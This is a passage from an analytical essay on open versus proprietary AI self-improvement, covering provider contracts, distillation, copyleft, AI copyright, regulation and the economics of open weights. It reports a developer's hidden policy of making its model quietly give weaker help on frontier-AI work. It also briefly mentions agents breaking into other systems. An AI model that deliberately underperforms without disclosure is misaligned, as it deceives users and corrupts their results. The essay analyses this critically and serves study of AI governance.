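These cases give the essay's claim limited support. OpenAI's rules delayed some of its most advanced work, as the essay predicted an owner's rules would. But the essay attributed such delays to the need to sell a coherent, reliable range of products, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain agents that had already broken into other systems. An open project with equally capable agents would face the same danger, and it might have no central service to shut down. In ordinary work, the limits on staff seem fairly loose, since one Anthropic engineer could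 start the AMD port and leave Claude to carry it out.

An outside programmer with a good idea for training Claude or GPT cannot see the training code, let alone test a change to it. The companies' figures cover the work of their own people and agents, so they don't measure how many useful changes are lost by excluding outsiders.

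## Licences, terms of service and laws on using a model to build a better one

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class that the general public could rent. It also disclosed, deep in a safety document, that the model would secretly give weaker help to people building frontier models. Anthropic made this visible to users within about two days, but the limit still applies. Contracts, licences and statutes also govern who may use one model to build a better one, and they treat open and proprietary developers quite differently.

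### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

The document was a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it ran to 319 pages and that the backlash began within hours. Under the original wording, which Willison preserved, Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier model development, such as building pretraining software or designing AI chips, but less well. Anthropic could alter the request before the model read it, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or make a small adjustment to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

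Anthropic gave safety as its reason, and the 11 June revision of its *System Card* (2026) keeps the argument that Fable 5 might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without equally good safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its contracts already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those contracts.

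*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's practical explanation for hiding the limit. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic could ship it quickly with few false alarms.

Secrecy would have been especially damaging to self-improving software. Someone who runs an agent overnight judges each proposed change by its score. If the agent quietly proposes worse changes, the scores stop rising, and the user may conclude that there are no more improvements to find.

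Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected more broadly in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that automatically becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He thought Anthropic was entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology requests because it told users when it sent those requests to a weaker model. He asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research, and suspected that it mainly wanted to protect its lead. Goldman also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who had co-led its effort to develop an AI scientist. Neyshabur thought concentrating these abilities would slow science down.

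Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and stopped concealing the limit, but kept it in place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* shows that Anthropic still switches a narrow set of tasks from current Fable models, up to Fable 5.2, to the less capable Opus 5. These include infrastructure for training across many machines, chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic itself used Mythos for similar work, writing kernels for AMD chips, though these may not count as non-standard.

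The visible limit can still disrupt an automated loop. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a repository of training code could trigger it even if the user's instruction would not. In Anthropic's apps the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Programmers who connect their own software to the model get only a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if the refusal comes before any output, the company charges them for requests about frontier models but not for requests about cybersecurity. The charge is meant to discourage people from testing the filter at scale.

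Even a visible switch is easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. People who tested Fable 5 had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus had done.

It is hard to tell how much of the policy is about safety. In the system card, Anthropic justifies the filter by the risk of faster AI development, but in its instructions to programmers it says the blocked requests could help develop competing models, which its contract restricts. One filter can serve both purposes. But if the worry is developers with poor safeguards, Anthropic could vet other laboratories and admit the careful ones, as it does for biologists. Its programmes for vetted users cover biology and cybersecurity, not frontier AI.

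Jeremy Howard responded to this policy by proposing that only the leading laboratory should refrain from using its best model for frontier research. He argued that Anthropic had done the opposite of what was safe by continuing to use its top model for research while hindering everyone else, which advanced the frontier and increased the imbalance of power. Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement at all. Willison quotes him as wanting to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", but Howard argued that a company that does want a slowdown should start with itself.

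The proposal would probably spread power more than it slowed progress. Suppose laboratory A's model scores 100 on some test and laboratory B's scores 90. B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. Now B has to stop and A may start, so the two can take turns building a better model. The rule would also give the best model to developers with weak safeguards, which is what Anthropic feared. Outsiders would struggle to check that the leader was complying, since its staff could use an unreleased model that nobody had ranked.

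### What the providers' contracts forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict using their rented models to build competitors, but their wording differs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual subscribers. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database of online contracts, quotes a similar clause from Anthropic's commercial terms for business customers. OpenAI has its own agreement for businesses, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* apply to programmers who build on Gemini.

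| Provider and type of customer | What the customer may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | Develop competing products or services, including by developing or training AI models | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | Build a competing product or service, train competing AI models, or help anyone else to do so | Anthropic's express approval, though this may apply only to resale |
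| OpenAI, individuals | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | A "Permitted Exception" |
| Google, programmers | Use the service to develop models that compete with it, or extract or replicate its models | None |

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older version, illustrate what the exception may allow. A customer could use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to train a model that sorts or classifies data, as long as no third party got that model.

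OpenAI and Google restrict competing models, whereas Anthropic restricts competing products of any kind. OpenAI's and Google's clauses therefore concern an agent's weights θ, while Anthropic's can also cover its scaffold Σ. The Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude to improve a coding agent, a type of product that Anthropic sells. Publishing an experiment is different from launching a product, but a start-up that sold the evolved agent would have more reason to worry about Anthropic's clause than about OpenAI's or Google's.

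The clause for individuals also leaves unclear whether it forbids training only models that compete with Claude or treats training any model as competition. On the strict reading, a subscriber couldn't ask Claude to run autoresearch on a toy language model. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since it expects its filter not to affect the vast majority of AI research. But the same terms forbid automated use except with an API key (a programmer's access code) or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. A hobbyist's overnight loop therefore depends on permission that Anthropic could narrow.

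The contracts give a model's owner more freedom than its customers to use conversations to improve models. Anthropic may train its models on individual subscribers' conversations with Claude unless they opt out. Even then, it may use any feedback they send and any conversations it flags for safety review. Subscribers may not use the same conversations to train a competitor. Business customers can get more protection. Under the *Business Terms*, OpenAI would not use their content to develop or improve its services.

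### Training on a rival's answers

The most heated disputes are about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A weaker laboratory can collect a stronger model's solutions to a few hundred thousand problems and train its own model to imitate them, which costs far less than working out how to produce them independently. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

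Lambert doubts that the public has enough information to judge such accusations. In Interconnects he distinguishes between a laboratory that tricks a model into revealing its private reasoning and one that pays for ordinary answers. He has little sympathy for companies that want governments to punish the second kind of laboratory, even though it breaks their terms. He also suspects that a company could stop its model from leaking its reasoning only by making the model less intelligent.

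A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the customer owns all the output but may not train a competing model on it. If the customer posts 10,000 answers on a public website and another developer downloads them, that developer hasn't agreed to those terms. OpenAI might have a claim against the customer, or under some other law, but unlike copyright, the clause doesn't apply to everyone who obtains the text. This weakness helps explain why Anthropic relies on filters and on finding false accounts as well as on its contract.

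Some licences for downloadable weights also restrict using a model to improve others. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred users from using the models or their output to improve any other large language model. Meta began to allow this with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, provided the new model's name started with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed separate permission from Meta. DeepSeek went further in January 2025, releasing its R1 model under the MIT licence and explicitly allowing users to distil it.

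For an open project, the permissive licences matter more than the lower price. A team that builds on R1 may train a direct competitor to it, publish the result and let others do the same, and it can use the weights without going through a filter. The terms for rented models favour the few companies with the best models, since each may train freely on its own model's output, though the clauses also stop them from using each other's.

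### Copyleft inside a company

Open-source licences and proprietary software both depend on copyright law. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Unbundling AI Openness* that copyright makes proprietary control the default. Programmers automatically get the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute their code. An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance, and copyleft makes that permission conditional.

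The condition applies only to versions that somebody distributes, which leaves a small gap for ordinary software and a very large one for self-improving software. Under version 3 of the GPL, a company may change a program and run it privately without conditions. It may also give the program to contractors who work on it exclusively for that company. The licence covers a program's output only if the output is a copy or adaptation of the program, which a trained model normally is not.

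A company could download a training library that an open project publishes under the GPL, and the company's agents could find a change that halves the compute needed to train a model. If the company then trains its next model with the improved library and rents that model to the public, it has distributed neither the library nor the model, so it owes the project nothing under the GPL. It can use the new model to improve the library again and repeat this any number of times, and the project may never find out.

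A stricter licence, the Affero GPL, closes part of the gap by requiring anyone who runs a changed program over a network to offer its users the source code. This could cover the software that answers customers' requests, but not the training library, which customers never interact with, so the company could still keep its best improvements private. The Reciprocal Public License goes further by requiring a company to publish even the changes it uses only internally. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, approved it, but the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, rejects it because the Foundation believes people should be free to make private changes. The licence would also be hard to enforce, since nobody outside the company can see the changes.

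Developers of self-improving software have mostly not tried to restrict how others use their code. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and autoresearch all use permissive licences, which let a company put the code in a closed product and sell it. These licences make adoption easier and suit researchers who want others to use their work.

### Copyright in code that a machine wrote

Both copyleft and ordinary proprietary licences assume that somebody holds a copyright. In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named his machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 2026.

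The case did not settle how copyright applies when a person and a machine work together, which is how most AI-assisted programs are written. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Depending on the facts of each work, copyright can still protect the parts people write, their creative changes to the machine's output, and their creative selection and arrangement of it.

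The companies' own contracts allow for the possibility that nobody owns the output, in which case there is no copyright to assign. Anthropic assigns its subscribers all its rights in Claude's answers, "if any", and OpenAI's *Business Terms* include the same two words.

A self-improving program could gradually lose its copyright protection. Suppose people write the first version and an agent replaces 5% of the remaining human-written lines in each round. After n rounds, the surviving share is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 49% after 14 rounds and less than 2% after 80, the number of rounds in each Darwin Gödel Machine search. Real agents often add code without changing the old lines, and a rewritten line may still copy the structure that people designed. Even so, a licence may cover less and less of the program as the loop runs without human editing.

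If a machine-written improvement has no copyright, an open project suffers more than a company that keeps its code private. A competitor can take the project's improvement, change it and sell the result, and the project cannot enforce its copyleft condition. The company also loses its copyright claim against anyone who copies its code, but it can fall back on trade-secret law, which requires no human author and protects valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This may already matter a good deal, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. However, trade-secret law doesn't stop a rival from independently discovering the same thing, and it doesn't protect code that a project publishes.

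A dispute over chardet, a small Python library, showed how AI can weaken copyleft even where the original copyright is secure. The library detects which character encoding a text file uses, and for years it was licensed under the LGPL, a milder form of copyleft. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0, a rewrite he made with Claude, under the permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet, objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence.

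Programmers have long avoided infringement with a "clean room". One team studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Pilgrim argued that the chardet rewrite did not qualify, since the maintainers knew the original very well. Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty directory and told Claude not to use the old code, and that a copy-detection tool found less than 1.3% similarity. Claude had probably seen chardet's code in training, and the traditional method has no way to deal with that.

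If Pilgrim is right that the new version is an adaptation of the old one, the LGPL still applies. If the new version is independent, the LGPL does not apply. And if a machine wrote nearly all of it, there may be no copyright for the MIT licence to cover either. Copyleft always allowed rivals to write their own version from scratch, but this used to take months of skilled work, so many accepted the licence instead. When an agent can do the rewrite in a few days, they have much less reason to accept it. Agents can also imitate proprietary programs, but a program is easier to rewrite when its source code and tests are public.

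### Public law

Governments have mostly based their AI laws on a model's size and the point at which it is released. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model need not prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and business users if it publishes the weights, describes the model's design and allows anyone to use, change and share it. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence has certain restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users, like Meta's 700-million-user clause.

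The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach that figure, which would cost roughly $21 million at $3 an hour. Above the threshold, both open and proprietary developers must assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties are harder for open developers to meet because they can't monitor or correct weights that people have already downloaded.

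The Act also has a gap similar to copyleft's, because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore improve a private model through several generations before some of the duties begin. Lawyers may dispute how far this exemption protects a company that already sells related models in Europe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions a compliance framework that covers both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

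The Californian law, in force since January 2026, does cover what developers do internally with their models. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would cost about $200 million on the same assumptions, and its strictest requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish their safety frameworks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which includes using an agent to help build its successor. The law has no exemption for open source, but nearly every volunteer or university project falls below its thresholds. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help researchers who can't afford their own.

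US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the largest models to put them through a federal testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refuse. Such a rule would be hardest on developers that want to publish frontier weights, because they would have to satisfy the government before a release they could not undo. A company could keep using its model privately in the meantime, unless the final law also covered internal use. American export controls on chips instead limit who can buy the hardware.

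## Developers that release model weights, and who pays for it

A permissive licence is of little use unless somebody has trained a good model and released it. The Mendel Gödel Machine and some of the autoresearch experiments could avoid renting a model only because the Chinese company Alibaba had paid to train Qwen and then let anyone download it. Volunteers have not yet raised enough money to train a model near the frontier. Open self-improvement therefore depends on companies continuing to have reasons to give away models that are very expensive to train.

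### Why a company gives away a model

Ordinary open-source software posed the same puzzle, since companies paid staff to write code that competitors could use for free. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) attributes much of this to self-interest. Programmers who contribute to a public project show future employers what they can do. Companies release code when they expect this to increase their earnings from something customers buy alongside it. The incentive is strongest for companies that are too small to compete in the main market or are falling behind its leader.

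Two companies with identical views about openness could still make different choices about releasing weights because their market positions differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading company earns $10 billion a year from renting out its model. Releasing the weights would halve that income and bring in $1 billion from other products, leaving the company $4 billion worse off. A company in fifth place earns only $200 million from its model. If it also loses half but gains $500 million from other products, it ends up $400 million better off.

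Sponsors sell different things alongside their models. Amazon rents out servers, so it earns money whenever somebody runs its open-weight model, Ergo, in its cloud. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), a large company's own service often includes optimisations and computing capacity that a small firm can't reproduce with the free weights. The paper calls these approaches "strategic market openness".

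Maurer and Scotchmer's *Open Source Software* lists another motive, which is to gain the benefits of a large network of users or deny them to a rival. A model that many people use attracts tools and free labour. When Meta released a small open model in August 2026, outside projects supported it from the first day (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A free model also limits what the leader can charge. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimated in July that DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest open model in the comparison, cost roughly 90% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the median open model was only about 15% cheaper.

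Low prices help a company win customers abroad, too. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a competitive choice that can cut a developer's costs or get it into markets where buyers care most about price. Downloadable weights also remove an obstacle for Chinese developers, because a foreign bank or hospital can run the model without sending its data to China. Recruitment is another motive for openness, as it was for OpenAI in 2016.

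A developer does not have to release everything to get these benefits. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of openness: access to the weights, access to documentation and training recipes, and the right to adapt and resell the model. All three make the model cheaper for customers to adapt. The paper treats the help a release gives later developers as a separate effect. A company that wants customers but not competitors will therefore share weights more freely than recipes, and may restrict resale.

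### Meta's change of course

Meta's main income is advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. It could give away a language model without losing that income. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that Meta at first tried to remove copies of its Llama weights that were spreading online. A few months later, on 18 July 2023, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

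Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more guarded in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed on 30 July 2025. He reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and described the progress as slow but undeniable. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave no example of the self-improvement and did not name it as the reason for caution. But self-improvement would be a commercial reason for caution as well as a safety one, because a model that helps to build its successor would also help any competitor that downloaded it to build a better model.

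Meta was also spending far more by then. *Life After Llama* reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. The reorganised laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary product in April 2026, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

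Zuckerberg changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when he promised in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* to resume "releasing some open source models soon". He argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg also criticised American restrictions that he thought benefited foreign laboratories.

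In October, Meta released the weights of an older model but not those of its most capable ones. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it offers only through its paid programming service and its coding tool (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, though it had already built Muse Spark 1.3. The open model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and fits on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its licence has "limited commercial terms", unlike Glimmer's.

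Meta's terms became stricter as its models became more capable. The smallest model has fully permissive terms, the middle one has commercial limits, and outsiders can only pay for access to the best. Zuckerberg's letter suggests a reason. He wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". Releasing a model that is a few months old preserves an advantage of about that length.

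He also described a problem specific to self-improving software. An AI that improved its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then exceed everyone else's combined intelligence while running on a fraction of the world's compute. If a system has a share f of all compute and an efficiency multiplier m that no one else has, it overtakes the rest combined when f × m exceeds 1 − f, or f > 1/(1 + m). With m = 100, a share of 1% is enough.

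Zuckerberg proposes that several laboratories build enough compute to keep up and devote most of it to people's own goals. But in this scenario the danger comes from an efficiency method that one party keeps secret. Publishing the training research would reveal such a method, but releasing weights, as Meta does, doesn't. PPC Land notes that the letter considers a world where one person has superintelligence and a world where everyone does, but not one where everyone has access and some have far more compute.

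### What the Chinese developers publish

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessor, K2.5. In *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), Moonshot says that it had to scale up without plentiful compute, and that new techniques yielded about 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. Moonshot published a technical report on how it achieved this compute multiplier, the kind of discovery that Anthropic told investors it keeps to itself.

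Two of the techniques show where savings like this come from. In a standard transformer, each new token is compared with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. K3 mostly uses Kimi Delta Attention, which needs less computation because it carries forward a running summary of fixed size. For every three layers of this kind, K3 has one that uses a more thorough form of attention. K3 is also a very sparse mixture of experts. Each token passes through only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, or fewer than 2%, so the model can have many parameters without using all of them at every step.

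Moonshot also released three pieces of infrastructure code. MoonEP moves data between GPUs that hold different experts, FlashKDA is a fast kernel for the new attention method, and AgentEnv runs large numbers of isolated environments in which agents practise tasks. Moonshot did not release the training data, so outsiders can't rebuild K3 from scratch, but other developers can use its methods to train other models, which Meta's release of Muse Spark doesn't allow.

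DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models under the same MIT licence as R1, with a technical report but no training data. In December 2026 it also open-sourced the code it uses to run models in production on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said these chips already handled substantial live traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

MiniMax's account of its M2.7 model, published in March 2026, most closely resembles the earlier cases. MiniMax described M2.7 as its first model to participate deeply in its own development. In one experiment, the model worked on a programming scaffold for more than 100 rounds. It studied failed attempts, planned and made a change, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. The company also estimated that the model could handle 30% to 50% of one research team's workflow, with people making the important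 decisions.

The experiment resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine because the model improved the scaffold Σ but not its own weights θ. MiniMax used its own tests, so outsiders can't check the 30% figure. It later released M2.7's weights but required permission for commercial use. People who download them get a model that the loop helped produce, but they would have to rebuild the loop.

| Model | Weights | Code | Training data | Method |
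|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Private | Private | Private | Mostly private |
| Muse Spark Open | Released, with commercial limits | Kernels for running it and tools for further training | Private | Model card and evaluation methods |
| Kimi K3 | Released under its own licence | Three pieces of training infrastructure | Private | Technical report |
| DeepSeek V4 | Released under the MIT licence | Code for running models on Huawei chips | Private | Technical report |
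| MiniMax M2.7 | Released, with permission needed for commercial use | Improvement loop kept internal | Private | Published summary |

No developer in the table releases its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that those that release weights are not always open about everything else. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but some of the best known were quite opaque, and the company Writer scored well without releasing any weights.

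### How far open models trail

The most recent measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) defines an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

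The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. These lags show no steady trend.

Even if open models stay a constant time behind the frontier, the difference in usefulness can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier doubles in usefulness every six months. The frontier model is then 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as useful as a model three months behind. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to three months, the same lag would mean a factor of 2, and with a doubling every month it would mean a factor of 8. Open developers would have to copy the frontier faster to keep this factor from growing.

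The gap is somewhat wider by other measurements. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for its four-month estimate. In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had stood half a year or more before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, shortly before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. All of these comparisons use public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and they use their private models to help build the next ones.

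Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who objected to Anthropic's hidden filter, thinks benchmarks overstate how good open models are. Weijin Research's *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* summarises his reasoning. Closed models handle unusual cases and unfamiliar tools better, which matters a great deal for agents doing long jobs but barely affects benchmark scores. Chinese laboratories compete for funding and rely heavily on benchmark results to prove their progress. Closed laboratories also learn from millions of their customers' real tasks, while developers of downloadable models rarely see how people use them.

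Evidence from actual use partly supports Lambert's argument. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only about four months behind by Raschka's measure. But they judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's programming service at the end of March. Lambert's argument therefore seems to describe the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026, at least for ordinary work. It is harder to tell whether the argument still holds for AI research, because the closed laboratories report on their own models and nobody has published a comparable account for K3.

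### Chips, export controls and pooled training

Compute limits the Chinese developers more than talent does. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Moonshot reports the speed of its FlashKDA kernel on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with those rules.

Chinese chips don't yet fill the gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A developer with 7% of a competitor's hardware would need a private multiplier of about 14 to match it. Moonshot's multiplier of 2.5 would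 make up only part of the difference, and competitors can use it too because Moonshot published it. The comparison covers only these two sites, not each country's total computing capacity.

A shortage of chips can also lead a company to release its model weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Moonshot gave up some revenue, much of which it couldn't have collected anyway. If export controls ended, Moonshot could serve more customers itself and would have less reason to let others do it.

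Zuckerberg wants the controls to continue, arguing that they have slowed foreign laboratories. But he opposes restrictions on foreign open models and wants American developers to have more freedom to train on other models' answers. Each of these positions would suit Meta, which can buy Nvidia's best chips and learn from Chinese weights.

Open developers could in principle do without a sponsor by pooling their hardware over the internet. The main obstacle is communication. Ordinary training spreads a model over many GPUs, which exchange corrections after every step through very fast cables. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours at 100 megabits a second. Pooled training reduces the communication needed by having each participant train a copy alone for a while and then send a heavily compressed summary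 of what changed. If the data is compressed a hundredfold, the same exchange takes about two minutes.

Participants can now train a useful model by pooling their computing power, but not one near the frontier. Covenant-72B was trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and its developers described it in March 2026 as the largest such run so far. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion). That much computing would cost roughly $1 million on H100s at $3 an hour each. It is about a twentieth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a two-hundredth of California's threshold.

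### Whether the supply would last

If companies mostly release weights because they are behind, they may stop when they get ahead. Meta's behaviour in October fits this prediction. It kept Muse Wonder for paying customers and gave away an older model, much as OpenAI did with its open models of 2025. Moonshot's record is more encouraging. When K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot still kept its promise and released the weights twelve days later (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). But Moonshot was not in the lead, and a company short of chips has less to lose by sharing than one that could serve the whole market.

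Developers that release model weights may run out of money. Lambert's main worry is that open models lack what he calls a funding loop. Anthropic uses the income from selling access to its models to build the next one, whereas much of what customers spend on an open model goes to whoever hosts it. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and any host with spare GPUs can try to undercut Moonshot. Lambert expects funding constraints to appear first in China.

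Even Meta has less money to spare than its advertising revenue suggests. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $31.08 billion on capital projects and had $784 million of free cash flow. If that spending had been 3% higher, with everything else unchanged, Meta would have had no free cash flow. It can borrow, and it could save money by training fewer models of its own, but investors who see such figures may ask why it gives any of its models away.

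Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has made the most extreme version of the economic objection. Krywko quotes him as warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI would lose a great deal of money in such a world, but the problem behind the rhetoric is serious. If free models pushed prices close to the cost of running them, nobody could recover the cost of training a new model by renting it out.

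The strongest reason to expect continued releases is that many sponsors don't need to make money from the models themselves. Amazon sells cloud computing, and Nvidia, which also releases open models, sells chips. Both gain when models are cheap and plentiful, whether or not they have the best one. Governments that don't want to depend on a few American companies also have a reason to pay. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that since 2023 the number of companies making open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones. If five sponsors each had an even chance of stopping next year, the chance that all five would stop would be only about 3% if they decided independently, but it is higher because a fall in AI investment or a new law on releasing dangerous models could affect all of them at once.

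Sponsors can also keep releasing weights under less generous terms. Moonshot's licence freely allows internal use and use inside a product but sets separate terms for other cases, and Meta and MiniMax limit commercial use. Charging the companies that host a model would supply some of the missing income but make the model less open, though this might hardly affect researchers who only want to run experiments.

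The supply of good models a few months behind the frontier therefore looks fairly secure while several sponsors with different businesses are competing. The supply of models at the frontier looks much less secure, because the first company to get there would have the most to lose by releasing its weights. If releases stopped tomorrow, people could still retrain K3.1 Pro, improve its scaffold and use it to write training code. But unless they found the compute to train a successor, their lag behind the frontier would grow from 93 days to about 15 months within a year, and by more if the closed laboratories' own models were speeding up those laboratories' work.

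## How computing power and freedom to modify decided these cases

Anyone may retrain an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few who download it could afford to train its successor. In most of the earlier cases, too, people were free to change a system but lacked the resources to make full use of that freedom. The table compares eight cases, counting AlphaEvolve and its open copies as one.

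| Case | What could be changed, and by whom | Who paid for compute | Could others copy the gain? | Who earned from it | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute's plan, 2000 | The core program, by anyone; the final version, by the institute | Users and the institute, under the plan | Never tested | Nobody | Planned as open, private by April 2001 |
| OpenCog, from 2008 | The code, by anyone | Sponsors and commercial projects | Yes, but few wanted the design | Nobody much | Open, grown out of a closed engine |
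| OpenAI, from 2015 | Early published work, by anyone; later models, by staff | Donors, then investors and customers | Early work yes, recent methods no | OpenAI and its investors | Open, then mostly closed |
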